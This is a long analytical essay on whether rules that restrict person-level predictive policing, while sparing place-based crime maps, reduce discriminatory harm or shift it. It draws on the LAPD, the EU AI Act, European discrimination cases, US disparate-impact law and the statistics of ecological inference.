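# Regulating AI by unit of analysis: whether rules on person-level, place-level and group-level models stop harm or move it

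## People, places and groups as units of analysis

Predictive policing uses statistical analysis to pick likely targets for police attention. A target may be a person judged likely to commit or suffer a violent crime, or a block where thieves are likely to break into cars overnight. Lawmakers and police chiefs have begun to treat these two kinds of target differently. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans some forecasts about individuals but leaves most forecasts about places alone. Such rules are meant to reduce discrimination, but police could still reach the same people by targeting their neighbourhoods. A similar problem arises when employers, lenders, advertisers and housing authorities may not score people on some ground but may score their postcode or social group.

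### One police force, two kinds of target

A police report of a shooting includes an address and often a name, so an analyst can count shootings by place or by person. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, 2019) describes how the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) did both for much of the 2010s. Under a programme called Operation LASER, analysts used arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after questioning people on the street to score candidates for a list of "Chronic Offenders". At first, a person received five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. Each "quality" police contact in the previous two years added one point. The twelve highest scorers in each division went onto that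 division's list.

The same programme also used addresses. Analysts plotted gun crimes on a heat map and drew boxes, called LASER Zones, around the densest clusters. A separate commercial product, PredPol, used ten years of data on crime types, locations, dates and times to mark squares, roughly 500 feet on a side, where a car was likely to be stolen or broken into in the next twelve hours. PredPol used no data about specific individuals.

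A person-based system gives a score or label to an identifiable individual. The Chronic Offender list was one, and Chicago's Strategic Subject List was another. The Chicago list gave residents a score from 0 to 500 for their likelihood of being "party to violence", as shooter or victim, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026). A place-based system, such as PredPol or the LASER Zones, scores an area such as a grid cell, street or district. A group-based system assigns people to a category or cohort and treats the members alike. Group labels can also be part of a person's score, as gang membership was in Los Angeles.

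There is a good case for police scoring places. The NIJ Journal's *From Crime Mapping* recounts how Lawrence Sherman, Patrick Gartin and Michael Buerger went through 323,979 calls to the Minneapolis police from one year in the mid-1980s and found that half of them came from 3% of the city's addresses and intersections. Sherman also found crime more concentrated around small places than around individuals, and asked why nobody was thinking about "wheredunit". *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which reports a field experiment, makes the moral argument that forecasts about persons single out individuals who may never have committed a crime, while forecasts about places give officers less opportunity to prejudge someone before they meet. This is probably the best reason for regulating the two differently, but it concerns what an officer believes before an encounter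 and leaves open what the officer does once in the forecast area.

In 2019 the LAPD chose to stop targeting individuals but kept targeting places. Courthouse News reported that the department would stop collecting information on the people it thought most likely to offend, and would rework its strategies for concentrating officers in high-crime areas. That autumn its chief, Michel Moore, told the city's police commission that the department needed location-based strategies. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that critics said PredPol, the department's place-based prediction software, brought heavier policing to minority neighbourhoods, and that Moore disagreed. The department dropped PredPol too some months later, in 2020.

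### Four meanings of "unit"

A rule about units can refer to any of four units: the one each record in the input data describes, the one the model scores, the one acted upon, and the one at which somebody measures the harm. Here, "unit of analysis" means the unit scored. The four often differ, but in a simple case they are the same. The LAPD, for example, used a person's arrests to score that person, sent officers to that person's door, and could have counted the consequences person by person.

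PredPol used data on crimes to score squares on a map. Officers with no calls to answer drove to a square to be visible there, and usually did nothing more. About 74% of the 24,247 visits in January 2019 lasted less than a minute. In the LASER Zones, officers also logged time under a code that covers pedestrian stops, vehicle stops and extra patrol. This time made up about 14% of their in-service hours, or a little more than one event per zone per day. Because the code combines stops with patrol, it doesn't show how many people the officers stopped. When officers did stop someone, they chose a person whom no system had scored. Within-place discretion means such choices, which officials make about individuals after a system has selected the place.

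The map may also help to justify the choice. American police need reasonable suspicion to detain someone, and the LAPD warned officers in its template for Chronic Offender bulletins that a bulletin alone did not provide it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson described a parallel concern that police could use a forecast of high crime in an area as grounds for more stops of the people there. The score for a block would then be part of the legal justification for stopping an individual. Courts have only begun to address this question. The R Street Institute cites *United States v. Curry*, a federal appeals case over what it calls a prediction-driven stop.

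Police can also score individuals but act on households. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office flagged individuals, some of them minors, as likely offenders and then sent deputies on repeated visits, often at night, to them and their families.

Two European court cases show the same separation without any predictive model. In the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, an electricity company put the meters of one mainly Roma district on pylons six to seven metres up, where customers could not read them, but mounted meters elsewhere at 1.70 metres. The company said it was fighting tampering and illegal connections in the district. One customer who complained, Anelia Nikolova, ran a grocer's shop there and was not Roma, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). In Denmark, a public housing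 law uses a group category to label places, and households have to move as a result. It covers deprived areas where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half the residents for five years, and requires plans to shrink the stock of public family housing there. The same court's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025) explains that tenants have lost leases under these plans.

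| Case | Unit of input | Unit scored | Unit acted upon | Unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPD Chronic Offender list | A person's arrests, gang label and police contacts | A person | That person, through letters, checks and visits | The person listed |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | A crime, with its place and time | A square about 500 feet across | The square, through patrols; at times one person, through a stop | People who live in the square or pass through it |
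| Meters in Dupnitsa | Tampering that the company said had occurred | A district | Every electricity customer in the district | Customers, Roma or not |
| Danish housing law | Residents' origins, along with social and economic conditions | A housing area | Households, through ended leases | Tenants, and the ethnic groups they belong to |

Analysts most easily get the last column wrong, because they have to choose it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, calculates separate gaps between racial groups and between neighbourhoods. It checks each for an equal share of police and for a share in proportion to crime, and these measures need not all improve together. Analysts also choose how to link a person to a place. Lettich (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, points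 out that work on spatial fairness assigns each individual to a single location, such as the home, though people regularly spend time in several. If police stop a commuter away from home, an audit by home address would assign the stop to a neighbourhood where it did not happen, while an audit by place of stop would miss where the commuter lives.

### Disparity, proxies and indirect discrimination

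Individual disparity is the difference between protected groups in the rate at which their members receive a treatment, whatever unit the system scored. If police stop 6% of one racial group in a year and 2% of another, the disparity is four percentage points, whether officers were using a list of people or a map of places.

Estimates of disparity depend on the population used for comparison. The Office of the Inspector General found that 53% of the 233 active Chronic Offenders were Hispanic or Latino, 31% Black and 15% white. It judged this roughly similar to the makeup of people the LAPD arrested for serious violent crimes from 2012 to 2018, who were 49% Hispanic or Latino, 34% Black and 12% white. This comparison can help check whether the list departed from the arrest record, but it cannot give the individual disparity, which requires the number of residents in each group. If the arrests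 were skewed, a list that matched them would be skewed too.

Unequal treatment is not always a burden. At the National Academies workshop, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe noted that more than 90% of shooting victims in Philadelphia were non-white and over half were shot within two blocks of home. He saw this as an opportunity for police to serve communities they had historically served badly. Residents may welcome extra patrols but not extra searches. For that reason, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* advises cities to count arrests, uses of force, contacts with citizens and crime victimisation, and to break down the counts by both neighbourhood and demographic group.

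A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a protected attribute such as race. Location is an unusually strong proxy in the United States. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trace the correlation between zip codes and race to practices such as redlining, the systematic refusal of mortgages and insurance to residents of particular neighbourhoods because of their race. Deleting race from the data therefore does not stop it from influencing the decision. Deleting location as well may remove information that a decision-maker can legitimately use.

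The result may be direct or indirect discrimination. Under EU law, discrimination is direct when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. It is indirect when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of some origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. American law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which depends on intent, and disparate impact, which depends on outcomes.

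In the Dupnitsa judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied both ideas to a measure aimed at a district. It held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. Otherwise, it would in principle be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it, which the Court thought unlikely. The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. Two steps in its reasoning matter well beyond electricity. It compared the residents with all the distributor's customers across the urban area. A comparison within the district would have shown no difference, since everyone's meter there was on a pylon. The Court also held that Nikolova could claim protection although she was not Roma, because she suffered the measure alongside Roma residents.

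Disparate impact is losing legal weight at federal level in the United States. In a final rule, the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination in federally funded programmes. Operation LASER was funded mainly by grants from that department. The Department of Transportation followed in June 2026, and the Justice Department has since argued that liability for disparate impact alone is unconstitutional, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). The Education Department abandoned the standard in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Fourteen state attorneys general responded in September with guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, which NFHA (2026), a fair-housing organisation,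 welcomed. These developments affect who can be held liable for a disparity, but not how it is calculated.

### When a rule stops harm and when it moves it

A rule about units of analysis stops harm if the individual disparity and the number of people wrongly burdened both fall when counted across every level. People are wrongly burdened if they are stopped, listed, visited at home or lose a service without having done anything to warrant it. A rule moves harm if both figures fall at the level it regulates but the harm reappears at another level.

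Both figures are necessary because they can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical city with two groups of 10,000 residents, a person list leads police to stop 100 people wrongly in a year, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. The city bans the list. Officers spend the time in hot spots instead and wrongly stop 60 people there, 50 from group A and 10 from group B. A count limited to stops based on the list would fall from 100 to zero. Across both levels, wrongful stops have fallen by 40, which is an improvement, but the disparity between the groups has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. In Dupnitsa, placing a non-Roma customer's meter on a pylon had the opposite effect, slightly narrowing the ethnic disparity while adding one person to the number wrongly burdened.

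So partial outcomes are likely, and it is often sensible to ask how much of the harm came back. The answer depends on what police would have done anyway. Ratcliffe said in the National Academies proceedings that "the comparison point is not no policing", because long before any algorithm, sergeants sent extra officers to areas they thought crime-prone, with biases of their own. The answer also depends on time, since patrols create records that may steer later patrols in a feedback loop.

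Some harms do not show up in either figure. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) objects that predictive policing targets people and groups before they have offended, which puts the presumption of innocence at risk, and that it amounts to mass surveillance. Changing the unit of analysis can itself make a real difference to such harms. A Chronic Offender bulletin included a person's booking photograph, home address, date of birth, arrest history and vehicles, none of which appeared in a PredPol square. Banning the bulletins could therefore protect the privacy of the people on them even if the map led to just as many wrongful stops. But the map can also cause harm that a count of stops would miss, because Amnesty expects people to avoid the areas that police target, even if a friend lives there.

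## What the legal texts forbid for people and allow for places

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law that separates forecasts about people from forecasts about places. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned some AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime. The best guide to the ban's reach is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which gives examples of both banned and permitted systems. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

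### The ban on predicting a person's crimes

Article 5(1)(d) bans an AI system only if it meets all three of these conditions. The system must assess the risk that a natural person (a human being, not a company) will commit a criminal offence. The assessment must rest solely on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. And somebody must sell the system, put it into service to make such assessments, or use it, so the ban can apply to a vendor as well as a police force.

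In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about an individual, such as their health, behaviour or movements. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics. The Commission assumes that the ban covers a system that picks out likely terrorists from their age, nationality, address, car and marital status. It thinks the ban is also likely to cover a tool that rates a child as a future offender because a sibling or friend has a high rating. The word "solely" causes most of the difficulty. A police force can't avoid the ban by adding a token fact to the profile, because any further element has to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

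So the Act treats where someone lives as a personal characteristic. An address can help make a prediction illegal when it is in a person's file, but not when it is on a crime map.

A good deal of person-level scoring remains lawful under Article 5(1)(d). The article makes an exception for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. Typically, the police have reasonable suspicion against that person. The Commission also applies the exception to tools that inform decisions on early release and pre-trial detention. In one of its examples, a judge consults a tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, along with their age group, social behaviour, income and employment.

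The ban also doesn't cover predictions of administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations, or most predictions about companies. Private firms can generally profile customers to protect their own interests, unless they are doing police work or have a legal duty to look for particular crimes, as banks do with money laundering.

The Los Angeles Chronic Offender list would be a hard case. It might fall outside the Act because its points system was fixed in advance, and the Act's definition of an AI system excludes software that only carries out rules written by humans. If a model had learned the points from data, the ban could well apply, because the list ranked people whether or not anyone suspected them of a particular crime. The police could reply that arrests and convictions are verifiable facts, but that reply would be weaker for gang labels or for the number of times officers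 had questioned someone.

### When a map becomes a profile

The Commission puts place-based crime prediction outside the ban because, in principle, it doesn't assess a specific individual. Its main example is a system that scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime, using past crime rates and street maps, so that police can decide where to patrol. PredPol would fit this description almost exactly. The Commission's two other examples are microphones that locate gunfire and software that predicts where smugglers have hidden drugs.

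The Commission acknowledges that the boundary between place-based and person-based systems is not always obvious. It regards a system as person-based if the system scores a location and then uses that score in profiling a person. Its example is a system that links area data to someone's home address and predicts that this person will offend, based on a profile that includes living in a high-crime area. A person-based system is banned only if its prediction rests solely on the profile.

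If software gives a street a high score for burglary, officers are allowed to patrol the street because of the score. But the system is illegal if it adds the score to a resident's profile and rates him a likely burglar on that basis alone. The rule differs when police already have evidence against particular people. For example, the Commission would allow software to combine area forecasts with number-plate readings from the cars of two suspected robbers if police already know that the two have discussed buying weapons online.

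In a more ordinary case, an officer sees the high score, drives to the street and stops a man because he looks nervous. The officer has combined a score for the place with a judgement about the person, but no AI system has profiled anyone. The ban in Article 5(1)(d) therefore doesn't apply, although the man may have the same experience as someone whose name was on a list. This gives vendors a reason to let the officer choose whom to stop.

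The rules restrict group-based systems more than place-based ones. The ban applies whether a system assesses one person or many at once. Police may draw up a general description of people who commit a certain crime, but once an AI system applies that description to an identifiable person, the Commission counts this as profiling.

### Social scoring of groups, schools and companies

The Act's ban on social scoring, in Article 5(1)(c), covers scores for "natural persons or groups of persons" based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics over a period of time. A score is illegal if it leads to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. One of the Commission's examples is a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from the nationality of a claimant's spouse or whether the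 household has an internet connection.

The word "solely" doesn't appear here. The practice can still be illegal when a human adds further facts and makes the final decision, if the AI output played a sufficiently important part. The ban can also protect people who share no characteristic covered by discrimination law.

Article 5(1)(c) normally does not cover scores for organisations, even when they affect individuals indirectly. The Commission gives the example of a score that affects all the citizens of a municipality through its budget. But it makes an exception when an organisation's score combines assessments of its members' behaviour or characteristics and directly affects those members, who could be a company's employees or a particular school's students. Coverage therefore depends on whose behaviour or characteristics were assessed and whom the score affects, as well as on the unit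 scored.

The same reasoning could extend to neighbourhoods, though the Commission doesn't go that far. A housing authority might, for example, score estates on their tenants' late rent, litter and truancy, then refuse repairs on the worst estates. This would resemble the school example much more than the municipal budget example. A score based on burglary counts would be harder to bring within the rule, since outsiders may have committed many of the burglaries. Police also have a broad exemption, because the Commission accepts scoring that uses data relevant to fighting crime and leads to justified and proportionate treatment. Article 5(1)(c) is therefore likely to matter more for landlords, insurers and welfare agencies than for police patrol maps.

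### Crime maps and the high-risk duties

Unlike the systems it bans, the AI Act's "high-risk" systems are legal but come with duties on risk management, data quality, human oversight and monitoring. Annex III lists the uses that qualify as high-risk. Point 6 covers law enforcement, including tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim (6(a)) or of offending (6(d)), and tools that profile people while crimes are being detected, investigated or prosecuted (6(e)).

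The European Commission wrote in 2025 that police tools for assessing a person's risk of offending are high-risk if they fall outside the ban in Article 5(1)(d). The same isn't true of maps, although commentators often say that any predictive policing system that escapes the ban is high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) excludes the mapping of locations from points 6(a), 6(d) and 6(e). Provided that they do not profile individuals, a system that predicts where people will become victims is outside 6(a), a burglary forecast for a neighbourhood is outside 6(d), and a system that gives neighbourhoods "criminality scores" is outside 6(e). Another example is a terrorism threat level for a district of government buildings, which the Commission reasons applies collectively to everyone in the district and singles out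 nobody.

| System used by police or a public authority | Banned by Article 5(1)(d)? | High-risk under Annex III, point 6? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a person, from a profile alone | Yes | The ban applies instead |
| Risk score supporting an officer's assessment of an existing suspect | No | Yes |
| Area score fed into a resident's risk profile | Yes, if the prediction rests on the profile alone | Yes, if the ban does not apply |
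| Burglary forecast for streets | No | No |
| Terrorism threat level for a district | No | No |
| Tax-fraud score for a company | No | No |

The exemption extends to some systems with very personal inputs. One example in the draft is software that compares crime reports to find series of crimes by the same offender. It may use descriptions of suspects and victims, their clothing and vehicles, and socio-demographic indicators. The Commission still puts it outside point 6(e) because its forecasts of future offences are not linked to a particular individual.

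The Commission reads point 6(d) as excluding assessments based solely on past criminal behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with its statement, in the same paragraph, that any one of the uses in 6(d) is enough to make a system high-risk. A score built only from a person's criminal record would probably count as profiling under point 6(e) anyway, at least during an investigation.

When a crime map isn't classed as high-risk, the main protection lost in practice is the duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must have ways to detect and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now lets providers and users of other systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for the same purpose where strictly necessary. But it doesn't require them to look for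 bias, as the law firm Orrick notes in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Act therefore doesn't require a vendor to check whether its map sends patrols disproportionately to Roma districts, though the vendor may have a legal basis for doing so.

The exemption could still change. The Commission published its draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that a final version was due by the end of the year. None had appeared by early December. The final guidelines could only interpret Annex III, so making crime maps high-risk would probably require amending it.

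The EU adopted the proposed delay to the high-risk duties. Under the Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, the duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Parliament and the Council blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, records that standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A system already on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later, according to Orrick, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force could use an older tool for scoring suspects until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties. For now, the Act treats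 that tool and a crime map much alike, since it bans neither and the duties don't yet apply to either.

### The case for the distinction and the objections to it

The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which authorities should judge people on what they have done, not on what software predicts from their characteristics. An EU directive already protects the presumption of innocence for suspects and accused people. The European Commission explains that the AI Act extends this protection to the stage before police have opened an investigation against a particular person. The argument applies much less strongly to a burglary map because it does not identify anyone as a suspect.

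Privacy is the other main reason. The European Commission argues that a system that analyses data at group level and processes no personal data isn't profiling. Privacy makes it reasonable for the law to treat the Los Angeles bulletins, which contain personal details, more strictly than PredPol's map squares.

Both reasons have weak points. A system that analyses groups can still process personal data, because crime counts often begin as reports about named people. The Commission also sets no minimum size for a place in the passages that exempt crime maps, and a score for a single house is close to a score for the family living there. Software that treated that score as a fact about the residents would be profiling them, but it is less clear whether software that only sent a patrol car to the address would be.

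In the terrorism example, the Commission treats the collective effect of a threat level as a reason for leniency. But a resident may see this effect as a violation of the presumption of innocence, because the threat level puts everyone in the area under suspicion, whatever they have done.

The objection that the data are biased seems the hardest to answer. The Commission warned in 2025 that using historical crime data to predict people's future behaviour could perpetuate or reinforce bias. Crime maps use the same kind of data. If officers have recorded more offences in a minority neighbourhood because they patrolled it more, removing names from the records does not correct the count.

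Exempting a map also limits redress. People affected by important decisions based on a high-risk system in Annex III will generally have a right to an explanation of the system's role. Someone stopped by police using an exempt map won't have this right, and may never learn that the officer was there because of a forecast.

The arguments for treating places differently from people are good reasons not to ban crime maps the way the EU bans some personal profiles, but much weaker reasons to leave the maps out of the high-risk category. That category would mainly require a police force to document the system, supervise it and have its data checked for bias.

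### Rules that do not stop at the person

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a more graduated approach in February 2023, when it ruled that laws on automated police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional. Hesse's police used software from the US company Palantir to search for connections across their databases. The court held that the laws violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to control the use of their data, because they allowed far-reaching analysis without requiring a sufficiently concrete danger.

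The court didn't forbid such analysis but tied the conditions for using it to how deeply it intrudes on people's rights. A method intrudes more if it reveals broader and deeper information about people, if it is more prone to error and discrimination, or if the connections it makes are harder to trace. By this standard, a burglary map made from times and places would need less justification than a risk score for a named person. But calling the output a map wouldn't be enough, because the court would also consider the data used and the method's tendency to discriminate. The AI Act's exemption for places addresses neither in any detail.

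Some American cities have banned predictions about both people and places. Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to try PredPol, banned predictive policing in 2020, defining it to include predictions of who is likely to commit crimes and where crimes will happen. Oakland's 2021 ban covers predictions about places, times, individuals and groups. These bans remove the easiest form of substitution, in which a police department replaces its list of people with software that maps where crime is likely.

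Oakland's ordinance, however, exempts software that only displays past crimes, for example on a heat map. An officer may therefore look at a map of last month's burglaries but not at a forecast of next month's. If burglars tend to return to the same streets, patrols could end up in much the same places with either map.

In the United Kingdom, the Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill in June 2025 to stop police from using AI and profiling to assess the risk that individuals or groups would offend. The House of Commons passed the bill that month without it. In August the government announced funding for an AI-assisted crime map of England and Wales to predict where knife crime and other offences are likely to occur. It wants the map in operation by 2030. British ministers are encouraging the kind of system that the EU has chosen not to regulate as high-risk.

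### Discrimination law and places

A system outside the AI Act must still comply with other law, and European discrimination law can apply even when no one has scored an individual. The clearest example is the Dupnitsa judgment on electricity meters (case C-83/14). The Court of Justice left open a finding of direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify than indirect discrimination.

In the CHEZ case, the EU Court of Justice told the Bulgarian judges what evidence could suggest direct discrimination. They could consider that the electricity company had placed meters out of reach only in districts known to have mainly Roma residents, and that it blamed Roma people for most of the tampering but failed to produce evidence of the tampering. They could also consider that the measure had lasted for many years and applied to every household in the district, whether or not the household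 had ever interfered with a meter. Much of this reasoning would also apply to an algorithm that marked a district for extra inspections. A company with good records of where tampering occurred would have a better defence, but it would still have to show that a less harmful measure would not work.

Denmark's housing law, the subject of case C-417/23, has an explicit ethnic criterion. If an area does badly on social and economic measures such as employment, education, income and crime, and also meets the law's test for "non-Western" residents, the housing association must plan to cut public family housing to 40% of the area's homes. An equally deprived area with too few such residents to meet the test faces no such requirement.

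In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that the Danish law might discriminate, directly or indirectly, on the basis of ethnic origin, and left the Danish court to decide whether it does. The law can affect tenants of any origin, as the pylons affected Anelia Nikolova in Dupnitsa. An authority therefore can't defend a place-level rule simply by saying it treats everyone there the same.

Police maps are harder to challenge in this way. Both cases relied on the EU's Race Equality Directive, which covers areas such as employment, housing and services to the public but doesn't mention policing. A separate EU directive on police use of personal data forbids profiling that results in discrimination, but it also wouldn't cover a map that profiles nobody. A resident would probably have to rely on national equality law or human rights law, and would need evidence of how officers had treated people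 in the area. Electricity customers and tenants therefore have stronger protection against place-level discrimination than people whom police stop in a hot spot.

In the United States, federal agencies now focus on intentional discrimination. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in 2025, so a police department that receives its grants no longer breaks those regulations merely because a neutral map leads to many more stops of Black residents. Individuals have been unable to sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that they could sue only over intentional discrimination.

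Geography can still be evidence of intent. In July 2025 guidance for recipients of federal funds, the Justice Department warned against using neutral criteria as substitutes for race, such as by recruiting in particular areas chosen mainly for their racial or ethnic composition. The guidance was mainly about diversity programmes, but the principle should apply equally to a police force that chose patrol areas because of who lived there. Intent would be difficult to prove, since a force that uses a crime forecast can say that it chose a square for its burglaries, and a plaintiff would have to show that race was the real reason.

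Some legal protection remains. Outcomes still count under some state laws, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. A federal agency cannot overturn that decision by changing its own rules. The decision can help a tenant or homebuyer whom a landlord or lender turns away because of a postcode, but it offers little to someone whom police stop in the same area.

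## Statistical theory: what area averages hide about individuals

Someone who wants to challenge a police map needs evidence of how officers treated different people in the area. Often the only figures available are arrests by district and a census count of each district's residents by race. Using those figures to estimate how often police arrested Black and white people is an example of ecological inference, which means estimating facts about individuals from data on their groups or areas. Political scientists have struggled with the same problem for about a century, because they have vote totals for each precinct but, since ballots are secret, no record of how each racial group voted. Most of the evidence on whether ecological inference works therefore comes from elections, but the mathematics is the same for arrests.

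### Robinson's correlations and the opposite mistake

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) measured the link between race and illiteracy in the 1930 US census, both for individuals and for areas. Among individuals aged ten or over, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation between the percentage of an area's residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions.

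Robinson's counts imply that 16.3% of Black people and 2.7% of white people were illiterate, a large gap despite the low individual correlation. But most people in both groups could read, so race was a poor guide to whether a particular person could. Someone who saw only the area-level correlation of 0.946 might have thought it an excellent guide.

Immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (9.9% against 3.1%), and the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy among individuals was 0.118. Across states, however, the correlation was −0.526, and across divisions it was −0.619, so places with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. *Bias in Ecological Regression* (Ansolabehere and Rivers, 1995) explains that most immigrants had settled in northern urban states, where the public schools were better and fewer of the native-born were illiterate.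 The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a relationship seen among areas also holds among individuals, and an analyst who made it with only the state figures would have got the direction of the relationship wrong.

The two correlations can differ this much because the individual one depends on how many people are both foreign-born and illiterate, while the area one depends only on how many people in each area are foreign-born and how many are illiterate. Many different overlaps fit the same totals. Robinson also showed that merging small areas into larger ones usually strengthens the area correlation, as it did when he went from states to census divisions. This is one form of the modifiable areal unit problem, the dependence of results on where boundaries are drawn and how large the areas are. A police force could report a weaker or stronger link between race and arrests from the same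 arrests by switching between beats and divisions.

Robinson's paper and the spread of opinion surveys led many social scientists to give up on area data, according to *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods*. In *Response*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) thought this reaction went too far. They reanalysed the 1930 census with a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of a person's own characteristics and of their state at the same time. Illiteracy differed greatly between states, and the states' racial and immigrant makeup could not explain the differences. Once the model allowed for those differences, the links between illiteracy and an individual's race or birthplace became considerably weaker. Illiteracy was higher in states with Jim Crow education laws, which segregated schools by race. Harvard Medical School reported that this was true of both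 white and Black residents, and that the effect was stronger for Black residents.

Subramanian and colleagues don't dispute Robinson's arithmetic, but they warn against what they call the individualistic fallacy, in which a researcher looks only at people's own characteristics and misses the effect of where they live. The estimate may include some effects of poverty, because Southern states had more in common than their school laws. The warning still applies directly to policing. A researcher who sees more arrests in Black districts may wrongly conclude that officers there single out Black people. Another who compares only individuals, adjusting for their arrest records, may miss that police used a map to send more patrols to some people's streets.

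### One average and two unknown rates

Suppose 1,000 people live in an area, 400 of them Black and 600 white, and police arrest 100 of them in a year. The number of Black residents arrested plus the number of white residents arrested must equal 100. Dividing everything by the population turns these counts into rates. If *x* is the Black share of residents, *y* the share of all residents arrested, *p* the arrest rate among Black residents and *q* the rate among white residents, then

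*y* = *px* + *q*(1 − *x*)

Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, call this the accounting identity. It involves no theory of how police behave and is true of any area, provided that the people arrested are among the people counted. (In a city centre where police mostly arrest visitors, a count of residents would be the wrong population.)

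In this example the identity becomes 0.1 = 0.4*p* + 0.6*q*. Police may have arrested 10% of each group, or 25% of Black residents and no white residents, or 1% of Black residents and 16% of white residents. All three pairs of rates fit the equation, so it can't show which is right. Adding areas doesn't solve the problem by itself, because each new area adds one equation and two unknown rates.

### The Duncan-Davis bounds

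The identity does rule out some rates. In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published a way to find the highest and lowest rates that fit an area's totals. Here the Black arrest rate must be between zero, if all 100 people arrested were white, and 25% (100 out of 400), if all were Black. The white rate must be between zero, if all 100 were Black, and 16.7% (100 out of 600), if all were white.

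In general, the Black rate is at most *y*/*x*, or 100% if that is lower, and at least (*x* + *y* − 1)/*x*, or zero if that is higher. Replacing *x* with 1 − *x* gives the limits for the white rate. The table applies these formulas to the same area and to one that is 90% Black with the same overall arrest rate.

| Area | Black arrest rate | White arrest rate | Black rate minus white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
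| 40% Black, 10% of residents arrested | 0 to 25% | 0 to 16.7% | −16.7 to 25 points |
| 90% Black, 10% of residents arrested | 0 to 11.1% | 0 to 100% | −100 to 11.1 points |

In the 90% Black area, the range for the Black arrest rate narrows, because 100 arrests among 900 Black residents is a rate of at most 11.1%. The range for the white rate widens until it is useless, because police could in theory have arrested all 100 white residents. An analyst therefore learns more about the larger group but less about the gap between the groups.

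Low arrest rates make the bounds less informative. The lower limit for the Black arrest rate rises above zero only if police arrested more people than there are white residents. If police arrested 100 people in an area of 1,000 that is 95% Black, at least 50 of those arrested must be Black, which puts the Black rate between 5.3% and 10.5%. Such areas exist, but in a more mixed area, arrests would have to be very common to raise the lower limit above zero. If every area in a city has more members of each group than arrests, the bounds for the whole city allow for everyone arrested to have been Black or for everyone arrested to have been white.

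Real area data often leave a wide range of possible rates for each group. Ansolabehere and Rivers calculated the bounds for Robinson's illiteracy figures from the state totals. Black illiteracy could have been anywhere from 0 to 41%, and white illiteracy from 0 to 5%, so it was unclear even which group had the higher rate.

When a measure affects everyone in an area, the rate for each group is known without estimation. Every meter in the Dupnitsa district was on a pylon, so the rate for each ethnic group there must have been 100%. Group rates become uncertain when a measure affects only some residents and officials choose which ones. Police patrols work this way, so area totals for a place-based system hide how officials use their discretion within each place.

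### Goodman's regression and the assumption behind it

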